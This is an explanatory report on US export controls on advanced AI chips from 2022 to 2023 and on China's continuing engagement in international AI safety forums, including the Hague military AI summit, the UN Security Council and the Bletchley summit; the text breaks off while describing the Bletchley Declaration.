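# China's international AI safety engagement and the US chip controls, 2022–2025

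## What the chip rules restrict and how engagement can be measured

Between October 2022 and December 2025, the United States issued several rounds of rules on China's access to advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), most of which tightened the limits, though a few relaxed them. Over the same period, China signed, proposed or joined a series of international statements on the risks of AI and held its first government talks with Washington about them. "AI safety engagement" here means attending, signing, proposing or hosting international talks or texts that address these risks. The question is whether the chip rules led China to abandon this engagement, left it largely unchanged, or pushed it towards forums where the United States has less influence.

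### How an export control works

An export control is a legal rule that requires a company to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technology abroad. Most of these goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same advanced chip can help a hospital diagnose patients or a weapons laboratory simulate nuclear explosions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 review by the auditors of the US Congress, lists six other departments involved in the chip rules, and officials from Defense, Energy and State review licence applications alongside BIS.

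Companies can sell advanced chips to China with a licence, but BIS starts from a "presumption of denial", so the seller must prove that its case is an exception. Officials keep some discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that in August 2025 they approved sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the US limits for China. The policy can therefore tighten or loosen without a new law from Congress.

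BIS can attach the licence requirement to the goods (any chip above a set performance level), to the buyer's purpose (such as a supercomputer in China) or to the work of American engineers in Chinese chip factories. It restricts particular buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) traces the list to February 1997, when it was created to name organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The list's obvious weakness is that it names organisations one by one. As of November 2025, the restrictions on a listed company did not automatically extend to its legally separate subsidiaries. Huawei, the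 listed Chinese telecoms company, sold its Honor business to a government consortium in November 2020, and Honor, which BIS never listed, resumed working with American firms.

Without further rules, a Chinese company could avoid most of these restrictions by ordering its chips from a factory in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closes that route with its foreign direct product rules. *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a page on the BIS website, explains that an item made abroad falls under US rules if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. Suppose a Chinese company on the Entity List designs a processor and a Taiwanese factory makes it using machines that embody US technology. If the factory knows who the customer is, it may need a US licence to ship the chip,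 even though no American handles it. BIS applied these rules to Huawei in 2020 and extended them to advanced computing chips for China in October 2022. The rules work because there are so few suppliers. GAO notes that some individual production steps depend on a small number of firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

### Why governments control chips

Training a large AI model requires an enormous number of calculations over a large body of data. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) count computing power ("compute") as one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are very hard to withhold because they are easy to copy and share. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that a government can count and whose shipment it can stop, and because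 a handful of companies dominate several steps of their production.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its data through the end of 2025 put the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese manufacturers cannot yet replace restricted chips on that scale. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory that AI chips need) as Huawei in 2026, and will still have about 11 times as much in 2028.

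Sastry and colleagues caution that some specialised systems, including military ones, could pose major risks with little compute, and that controls give buyers a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain. They also discuss using compute for safety policy, for example through an international registry of AI chips. Any such scheme would need Chinese cooperation over the same hardware that Washington is withholding, which is one reason it matters how the two policies interact.

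### What each government gives as its reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the American case in the release that accompanied the first rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS wrote that China uses such chips and computers to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve its military planning and to "commit human rights abuses". One official added that Beijing uses supercomputing to monitor and track its own citizens. The rules cover ordinary commercial buyers because of what American officials call military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of drawing on civilian technology for the armed forces. The officials argue that this policy means a seller can hardly know where a chip will end up.

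The controls also have a broader aim, which is to preserve the US lead in technology. In September 2022 the US National Security Advisor said that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. The Congressional Research Service describes the controls as an effort to sustain the American lead and slow China's development of competitive capabilities. This aim is hard to reconcile with a narrow military purpose, and it gives some support to China's complaint of containment. Neither the military aim nor the broader one concerns accidents or AI systems that escape human control, the usual subjects of AI safety talks, so a Chinese official can reject the chip rules and attend a safety summit without contradiction.

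In April 2022, six months before the first chip rules, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out China's objection to such restrictions in full to the United Nations, in *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022). The ministry argued that all countries have an inalienable right to use science and technology for peaceful purposes, and that "certain countries", moved by a Cold War mentality, were using national security as a pretext to block technology transfer in fields such as AI and semiconductors. It called their unilateral sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction" (the application of one country's law to companies in another) illegal. It still affirmed every state's sovereign right to export controls, and proposed that countries discuss universally applicable rules and lists under the UN General Assembly.

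The wording has barely changed since. When the US added Chinese companies to the Entity List in October 2025, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused it of stretching the concept of national security too far and abusing export controls. Business Today's *China Accuses US Of Undermining Global Semiconductor Supply Order* (2026) carries much the same complaint from June 2026. Because the wording is so stable, the complaint's presence in a Chinese text on AI is not evidence of a reaction to any particular chip rule, though a change in how often or how sharply it is made might be.

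### Who speaks for each government

Chinese statements on AI come from offices with different jobs. President Xi Jinping sets the overall position. In 2023 he put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative, which officials have repeated ever since. The vice foreign minister still cited it as the blueprint two years later, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025). Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, the cabinet that issues the major plans for developing AI. The foreign ministry runs AI diplomacy, and its arms control department coordinates AI policy across the ministry. The science ministry advises the leadership on where the technology is heading. The commerce ministry handles export controls, so protesting the chip rules is part of its ordinary work.

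The division is not strict. Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* reports that an official of the internet regulator, which writes most of China's binding AI rules, also complained about chips at a November 2023 press briefing promoting Xi's initiative. The official attacked a "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain.

Sheehan's 2026 guide to these offices, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, finds that the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk. He warns that outsiders can see little of the internal rivalries. Beijing's choice of envoys still provides some clues. It sent a vice-minister of science to the British AI summit in 2023 and a vice premier to the Paris summit in 2025. The foreign ministry's North America department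 led the 2024 talks with the United States. Its arms control department co-chaired the dialogue with Britain a year later, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers a plausible explanation for the American case, which is that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once seen climate talks.

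In the US, BIS writes the chip rules. The National Security Council and the State Department led the 2024 talks, and Commerce was also in the delegation. By mid-2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, appeared to be leading a new dialogue. So in both capitals, the officials who fight over chips are mostly not the ones who discuss safety, and either kind of work can continue for a while without the other.

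### Counting engagement by channel and form

Each instance of Chinese engagement needs two labels, channel and form, because a single tally would hide most of what matters. The channel is where the engagement took place: talks with the United States, AI summits, the United Nations, forums on military AI, or unofficial dialogue between scholars, scientists and former officials who do not speak for their governments (often called Track II). The form is whether China attended, signed, proposed or hosted.

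Engagement can shrink in one channel while it holds in another. The United States and China held formal talks on AI in May 2024, and two years passed before their presidents agreed to launch a new dialogue. Meanwhile, China held its dialogue with Britain and hosted a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai. Counting only talks with the United States would show a collapse, while counting everything together would show steady activity and obscure the fact that the two countries with the most advanced AI had no regular official meeting on its dangers.

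The forms of engagement also differ in how much they depend on China's choice. A government cannot attend a summit without an invitation or hold talks with a partner that has lost interest. Geopolitechs describes Washington as lukewarm about the dialogue after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders believed their invitation to the British summit had come at the last minute, and that foreign contacts told China it would need its own AI safety institute even to be considered for a new international network of such institutes. China's absence may therefore reflect someone else's decision. Its proposals and the events it hosted are better evidence of what Beijing wanted.

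A signature and a working exchange should not count equally as engagement. In 2021 China signed UNESCO's guidelines on AI, which ban social scoring and mass surveillance. Signing the non-binding guidelines required very little of China, and CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) expected its surveillance programme to continue regardless. The 2024 talks with the United States produced no joint statement or project, so a count of signed texts would score them at zero, even though officials from six Chinese bodies met American counterparts to discuss AI risk. The only public accounts of what they said are the readouts, in which each government summarises the meeting itself, and these can differ.

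Some bodies fall somewhere between official and unofficial dialogue. The China AI Safety and Development Association, for example, brings together existing institutes and well-connected experts and represents the country abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds its leaders' claim of government support credible but the exact relationship unclear. The count also leaves out all private contact. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, found experts in both countries who worry about loss of control, but they used only public statements and make no claim about what policymakers discuss in private.

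### The position before October 2022

China was already active on military AI before the United States issued its first chip rule in October 2022. On 13 December 2021 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Li described it to Xinhua (2021), the state news agency, as China's first proposal on regulating military uses of AI and the first of its kind under the treaty. In the paper, China asked major countries to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" through AI. It also wanted weapon systems to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. These were appeals with no means of verification. The closing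 paragraph opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and asked countries to remove man-made barriers in science and technology. China was thus already complaining about containment, in a text on AI risk, almost ten months before the chip rule.

Eleven days later, on 24 December 2021, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), which noted with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persisted. The resolution, which passed by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions, gave China a separate UN platform for its objections to export controls. China Daily (2021) called the draft China's first arms control proposal at the UN in 30 years. The People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted under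 the weapons treaty in July 2022, repeats the earlier paper's statement that the security governance of AI is a common challenge for mankind.

Other channels of engagement started from close to zero, for reasons unrelated to chips. The series of AI summits began in November 2023, and the US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in May 2024. Growth in these channels after October 2022 therefore partly reflects their being new. The starting date of the controls is also slightly unclear. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the first disclosure of limits on Nvidia's and AMD's sales of high-end AI chips to China to 1 September 2022, five weeks before the October rule.

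## October 2022: the first chip rule and the year that followed

BIS released the first round of chip rules on 7 October 2022. According to GAO, BIS had begun drafting them that spring. Partly to stop buyers from stockpiling, it published an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public has finished commenting. The limits on chipmaking tools applied immediately, the limits on work by Americans applied from 12 October, and the limits on chips applied from 21 October.

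### The two chip limits and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the full text of the rule, requires a licence to send a chip to China only if the chip reaches two limits at once. One is a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication makes speeds at different lengths comparable. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both come to 4,800.

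The other limit, 600 gigabytes per second, applies to the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at a time, and the chips must keep passing results to one another, so slow links leave fast processors idle. The rule does not test whether a chip is "for AI". In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), the official presenting the rule told companies that only the chip's technical specifications counted.

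The rule only just covered Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI. Nvidia rates it at about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 16 × 312 = 4,992, about 4% above the performance limit. Its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could comply by reducing one figure. Lee (2022) reports in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that on 7 November, a month after the rule, Nvidia confirmed it was offering a new chip in China called the A800. It could replace the A100, but its connections were slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule also covered chips that users could program up to the limit, which is presumably why Nvidia stressed that the A800 could not be reprogrammed in this way. An analyst quoted by Lee thought the A800 looked like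 a repackaged A100 and was a clear step down for data centres that link thousands of chips. Customers using only a few chips would have lost much less.

Until BIS closed this gap a year later, Chinese companies could legally buy a slowed version of the A100, so the chip limits hurt them less in the first year than the text of the rule suggests. Beijing's conduct in AI forums that year is therefore slightly weaker evidence of how it behaves under pressure.

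### Chipmaking tools and American workers

The limits on chipmaking were harder to design around. BIS added certain advanced machines to its control list, so any sale of them to China needed a licence. Kendler said these tools were essential to high-end chip production and made only by American companies. BIS also required a licence for any item covered by US export rules, however ordinary, if the seller knew it would help make advanced chips at a factory in China.

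The Bureau of Industry and Security defined "advanced" separately for each kind of chip:

| Kind of chip | Factories covered |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, which do the processing | Those using non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres, or below |
| DRAM, a computer's working memory | Those at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |
| NAND, used for storage | Those making chips with 128 layers or more |

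License applications for Chinese-owned factories face a presumption of denial. BIS decides case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries.

The rule also restricts people. A "US person" includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. Such a person needs a licence to supply or service equipment for an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if the equipment falls outside US rules. For example, BIS may have no authority over a Japanese machine in a Wuhan factory if the machine has nothing American in it, but it can forbid an American engineer to repair it. Earlier rules of this kind generally applied only when the US person knew the work would contribute to weapons. BIS dropped that condition for advanced chips, citing military-civil fusion.

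Finally, BIS extended the licence requirement for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List to cover more goods made abroad with US technology. Most of the 28 are supercomputing centres, universities and chip designers, but four are well-known AI companies: SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Yitu.

### Protests and a complaint to the World Trade Organization

The next day, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony", according to an Associated Press report carried by The Independent. On 10 October the commerce ministry called the measures "technological bullying", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Criticizes New US Export Controls* (2022). The ministry also welcomed the removal of nine Chinese organisations from the Unverified List, which covers companies whose identity and business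 BIS has been unable to check, and said that a solution good for both sides was possible. BIS had removed the nine on 7 October, the same day it added 31 others to the list.

On 12 December 2022 China took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) by requesting consultations, the compulsory first stage of a case. China's central legal claims, as set out by Jaffe (2026) in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, are that the United States treats exports to China worse than the same exports to other WTO members, and that its licences amount to an export ban that trade rules forbid. China also complained that Washington, before publishing the rule, had told certain chip companies to apply for licences.

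The United States agreed to talk but denied that the WTO could rule on the matter. In its January 2023 reply, it argued that national security questions are political matters that WTO judges cannot review, and that each country decides for itself what its security requires. The position dates back to at least 1949, when Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences under the same treaty and lost by 17 votes to 1, with only its own vote in favour. Jaffe still considers China's case "a surprisingly close call", partly because nobody has properly litigated the question since.

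Winning its WTO complaint against the chip controls might not have helped China much. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports that Washington was blocking the revival of the WTO's appeal body and, only days before the complaint, had rejected a ruling against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The article wrongly places the chip controls in the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. China amended its complaint in February 2023, September 2023 and January 2025, but as of April 2026 the case had still not gone before a panel of judges. China has done little to force a decision, so the complaint looks like a way of keeping a formal objection on record.

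China also objected to US efforts to get other countries to join the controls. In April 2023, it asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to confirm an alleged agreement to curb chip exports to China, and called for closer WTO supervision (Taipei Times, 2023).

### The ethics paper of November 2022

China continued its work on AI governance. On 16 November 2022, 40 days after the chip rule, Ambassador Li Song submitted a position paper on the ethics of AI to a meeting in Geneva of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to Xinhua (2022). Li had presented the military AI paper under the same treaty, but it was an odd venue for the new paper, which dealt with AI in general.

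The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), which is included in AGORA, a database of AI policies, asks governments to put ethics first and to set up rules and ways of holding people accountable. It also calls for human control over AI research and development, stronger privacy protection and opposition to exclusionary practices. The paper is not binding, so China took on no duty to report or submit to inspection. If China didn't follow it, other countries could only point to what it had said.

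Work on the Geneva paper probably began before October. China had already produced the military paper, and in March 2022 its leadership had issued domestic guidelines on the ethics of science that named AI as a priority for legislation. The date when officials began drafting the Geneva paper is not public. The paper is evidence, at most, that Beijing did not withdraw or delay it because of the chip rule.

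Chinese officials easily kept the chip dispute separate from AI safety. On 14 October, Mao Ning promised that China would work with the international community against "bullying practices" in technology, according to Xinhua's *China to work with intl community to oppose protectionism, bullying practices* (2022). Five weeks later, she promised to work with the international community on the risks of AI, according to Global Times' *China calls for strengthening AI ethical governance at Convention on Certain Conventional*.

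### The Hague, February 2023

The military AI summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 is a better test, because China had to decide whether to support a text proposed by other governments. The Netherlands organised the summit and South Korea co-hosted it. It was the first international summit on military AI, with about 2,000 delegates, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), and it ended with a joint "call to action" on the responsible military use of AI. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported that more than 60 countries supported the call, including China and the United States. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, puts the number at 57, with Russia the only permanent member of the UN Security Council missing.

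The endorsing countries committed to little. They agreed to give the responsible use of military AI higher priority on the political agenda, support further initiatives, and follow their existing obligations under international law. Critics quoted by Sterling pointed out that the document was not legally binding and failed to address weapons that could kill without human intervention or the risk that AI might escalate a conflict.

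China was interested in military AI before the chip rule, but it endorsed the text at the summit four months after the rule, when it had reasons to stay away. In late January the press had reported that the Netherlands and Japan would join the American limits on chipmaking tools. In early February the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, and its secretary of state had postponed a visit to Beijing. China still joined the United States in endorsing a document the Dutch had sponsored. Endorsing it required little of China, but staying out would also have been easy, and China would not have been alone, since Russia was absent.

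China did not support every proposal on military AI. At the summit, Washington proposed its own framework, while China recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. China was not among the 45 countries that joined the American-led declaration that November. Analysts told Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. In 2024 it also declined to support the successor to the Hague text. The chip rule does not explain these refusals well, because China had been taking its military AI proposals to UN forums since 2021, the year before the rule.

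### The Security Council, July 2023

Britain, which chaired the UN Security Council in July 2023, called the Council's first meeting on AI, held on 18 July. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, set out principles for governing AI that included putting ethics first, keeping systems safe and controllable, and using them for peaceful purposes. He wanted people to be able to stop an AI system at a critical moment, and he supported a central role for the UN in making rules. He also accused unnamed developed countries of obstructing the technological progress of others.

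The meeting produced no resolution, so it placed no new obligations on China. No one could have planned it before the chip rule as a response to the new wave of chatbots, because that wave began when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. China's attendance is almost no evidence of engagement, since a permanent member has a seat at every meeting. Zhang's speech is stronger evidence, because he devoted much of it to the control of dangerous systems when he could have talked about chips instead.

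### A year with no American channel to lose

Beijing sometimes cuts off talks to punish Washington. In August 2022, two months before the chip rule, it suspended climate talks and several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It could not do the same with AI, because the two governments had no official talks on the subject. China did not stay out of new forums in the year after the rule, which is the only evidence from that year on whether it withheld engagement on AI in response.

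The evidence here is weak because it consists mostly of one non-binding endorsement at The Hague. The effect of the controls is also hard to isolate because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the chip rule, and governments everywhere suddenly had more to say about AI. China's activity might have grown even faster without the controls, but this could not be detected from a simple count of papers and meetings.

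In May 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, an American memory company. In July, two weeks before the Security Council met, the commerce ministry announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, would require licences. Beijing gave security reasons for both measures, though many observers saw them as retaliation. The measures restricted trade in chips and their materials but did not affect China's participation in talks on AI.

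## October and November 2023: a tighter chip rule and the Bletchley Declaration

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its second round of chip rules on 17 October 2023. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (BIS, 2023) lists three measures: a rule on AI chips, a rule on chipmaking tools and additions to the Entity List. The Entity List additions took effect that day. Most of the rest was due to take effect a month later, though the US government soon told Nvidia to stop shipping some chips immediately. Fifteen days after the announcement, a Chinese vice-minister shared a stage in England with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had written the rules. Both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of advanced AI.

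### A density limit in place of a speed limit

Nvidia had stayed within the 2022 rule by slowing the connections between its chips. Besides the A800, it sold China the H800, a slowed version of its more powerful H100. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), the A800 was a top seller there.

In October 2023, a year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips outside it offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. The Bureau removed the connection-speed limit, so processing performance alone could bring a chip under the rule. The rule now covered the A800, because Nvidia had kept its processing performance the same as the A100's, above the limit of 4,800. It also covered the H800, which exceeded the limit by much more.

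If officials had kept only the 4,800 limit, Nvidia could have sold chips scoring slightly less, and its customers could have bought more of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks officials wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 but saw that this would also catch discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. To tell modern chips from old ones of similar processing power, they chose performance density, which is a chip's processing score divided by the area of its processing silicon in square millimetres. Newer designs fit more processing into less space, so a high density is a rough sign of an advanced chip. The area includes the small memories built into the processor but excludes separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

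A hypothetical data-centre chip performs 200 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and has 500 square millimetres of processing silicon. Its score is 16 × 200 = 3,200, so a company could have sold it freely under the old rule. Its density is 3,200 ÷ 500 = 6.4, which is above the new limit of 5.92 for chips of this power, so the seller now needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse.

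The designer could spread the same circuits over 800 square millimetres, which lowers the density to 4.0. The chip then falls into a lower tier, where the seller notifies BIS and the US government has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a licence. To escape that tier too, the designer would need to bring the density below 1.6, which would take more than 2,000 square millimetres of silicon, over four times the original area. Such a chip would cost much more to make for the same computing power.

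| Processing performance | Performance density | Sale of a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, decision within 25 days |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, decision within 25 days |

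Chips not designed or marketed for data centres need only the notice, and only if they score 4,800 or more, as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip does. The limits apply to a circuit board as a whole, so a company cannot avoid them by mounting several weaker chips on one board.

### More countries and thirteen Chinese companies

The 2022 chip limits applied to China and Macau. By CSET's count, the new rule extended them to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. By default, BIS refuses licences for countries under a US arms embargo and approves them for the others, unless the buyer is owned by a company from China or another embargoed country. For most of the added countries, the requirement therefore mainly lets Washington see where the chips are going.

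BIS was responding to reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Its new rule requires a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. CSET gives the example of two data-centre operators in Saudi Arabia that want Nvidia's H100. BIS would probably deny a licence to a subsidiary of Alibaba but grant one to a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. The rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from foreign cloud providers. CSIS notes that iFlytek, which was on the Entity List, had already used A100 chips this way, but BIS only asked for public comments on the problem.

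The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) names 13 Chinese organisations, which the bureau described as two companies and their subsidiaries, involved in developing advanced computing chips. Seven have Biren in their names, three have Moore Thread, and the other three are Light Cloud (Hangzhou) Technology, Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing) and Suzhou Xinyan Holdings. Factories outside the United States that used American technology to make chips for them also needed a licence, so the companies could no longer count on manufacturers in Taiwan.

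This round put more pressure on Beijing than the first, because it closed the gap that had let Chinese companies buy the A800 and restricted two of the Chinese firms that might have supplied a replacement. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by accusing the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

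### The Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing, in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contains a short preamble and eleven recommendations to all countries. It is a statement of Chinese policy that no other government had to sign.

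Several recommendations concern risk. China wants AI to remain under human control at all times and developers to build systems that people can explain, predict, monitor and trace. It asks countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent in military uses of AI, and to work together to keep the technology from terrorists and organised criminals. It also proposes a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, with closer management of riskier AI. China does not specify who would run the tests, what would count as high risk, or what should happen to AI that fails.

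In the same text, China argues that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", a phrase broad enough to protect its own one-party government. It says that companies selling AI abroad should obey local law, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. It also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

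China asks developers to make AI available to the public on open-source terms, so anyone can obtain and modify it. This would help countries that cannot train large models themselves, and also help Chinese companies catch up. But a developer that has published a model can't take it back or stop others from removing its safeguards, and the Initiative doesn't address how this conflicts with its recommendations on control.

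China supported "discussions within the United Nations framework" about creating an international body to govern AI. This was a modest commitment, and China did not propose what powers the body should have. It also wanted developing countries to have a greater say and to receive help building up their own AI.

### Whether the Initiative was a reaction to the rule

Less than a day passed between the rule and the Initiative, since Xi spoke in the morning and Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Washington in October. By 13:52 that day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had posted a summary of the Initiative's core points, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, links to a full text in Chinese and English on the internet regulator's website, at an address dated 18 October. Officials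 could hardly have drafted, cleared and translated eleven recommendations overnight.

Much of the content also repeated earlier Chinese proposals. In its Geneva paper of November 2022, China had asked governments to put ethics first, and its UN ambassador had called for human control in the Security Council in July 2023. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, a February 2023 paper on Xi's initiative that is included in the AGORA database, had called for international AI governance frameworks with broad participation. The foreign ministry grouped the new Initiative with the Global Security Initiative and with proposals on development and civilisation. The forum gave Xi an audience of leaders from developing countries, and several of the recommendations address them. The Belt and Road calendar therefore explains the date much better than the chip rule does.

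That rules out a reaction to the measures of 17 October, but not to American chip policy in general. The first round of controls had been in force for a year. Rumours of a second had been public since at least July, when, according to CSIS, the American semiconductor industry's trade association responded by calling for dialogue. The drafters could have written the passages on equal rights and supply chains with either round in mind.

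They were probably also thinking of the British summit. State television reported beforehand that the Chinese delegate was expected to raise the Initiative there, according to China Daily. The Initiative let China attend a Western-run meeting with a rival proposal of its own. On 23 October, China's UN ambassador also sent the text to the Secretary-General in a letter, which the UN published as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). In the first days of November, an official of the internet regulator proposed that Chinese standards bodies use the Initiative as a guide, SESEC reports.

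### The dispute over inviting China

Britain had planned its AI Safety Summit for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed in September that China was invited. According to HuffPost UK, he argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading countries in AI. The timing was awkward because British politicians were arguing about an alleged Chinese spy in Parliament.

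Much of the opposition came from the government's own party. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance on China smelled of appeasement, according to The Independent. Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. She asked him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). In a speech on 26 October, Sunak acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, as *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* reports.

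On the same day, nine days after the chip rule, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said China had accepted. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) adds that the government expected Beijing to attend but would wait and see. Neither side has published the date China accepted, so China may have decided to go before it knew about the rule, but it still had two weeks after the rule to change its mind. The Chinese complaint that the invitation came at the last minute is hard to reconcile with Cleverly's announcement in September, unless the formal invitation arrived much later.

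### Wu Zhaohui at the opening session

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union attended the summit, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as well as the main Western powers. Executives of AI companies, academics and civil society groups joined the officials for the first day's roundtables, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening session. He said China was willing to step up dialogue on AI safety "with all sides" and contribute to an international governance framework. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported his call for a system of testing and assessment. Reuters reported that he also said countries of any size have equal rights to develop and use AI, and called for AI to be open to the public. The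 Chinese delegation wanted developing countries to have more say, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

Bill Drexel, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told Henshall that the line about equal rights alluded to the American chip restrictions. It may well have, but it comes almost word for word from the Initiative, as do Wu's remarks on testing and on a "people-centred approach". Delegates who had followed the Belt and Road Forum would have heard very little new. Wu restated China's existing position, including its complaint, and did not sharpen it in response to the new rule, at least in the parts of the speech that the press reported.

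### What the countries agreed to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is mainly about "frontier" AI, meaning very capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The countries recognised that people might deliberately misuse such models and that developers might fail to keep them in line with human intentions. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that the models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

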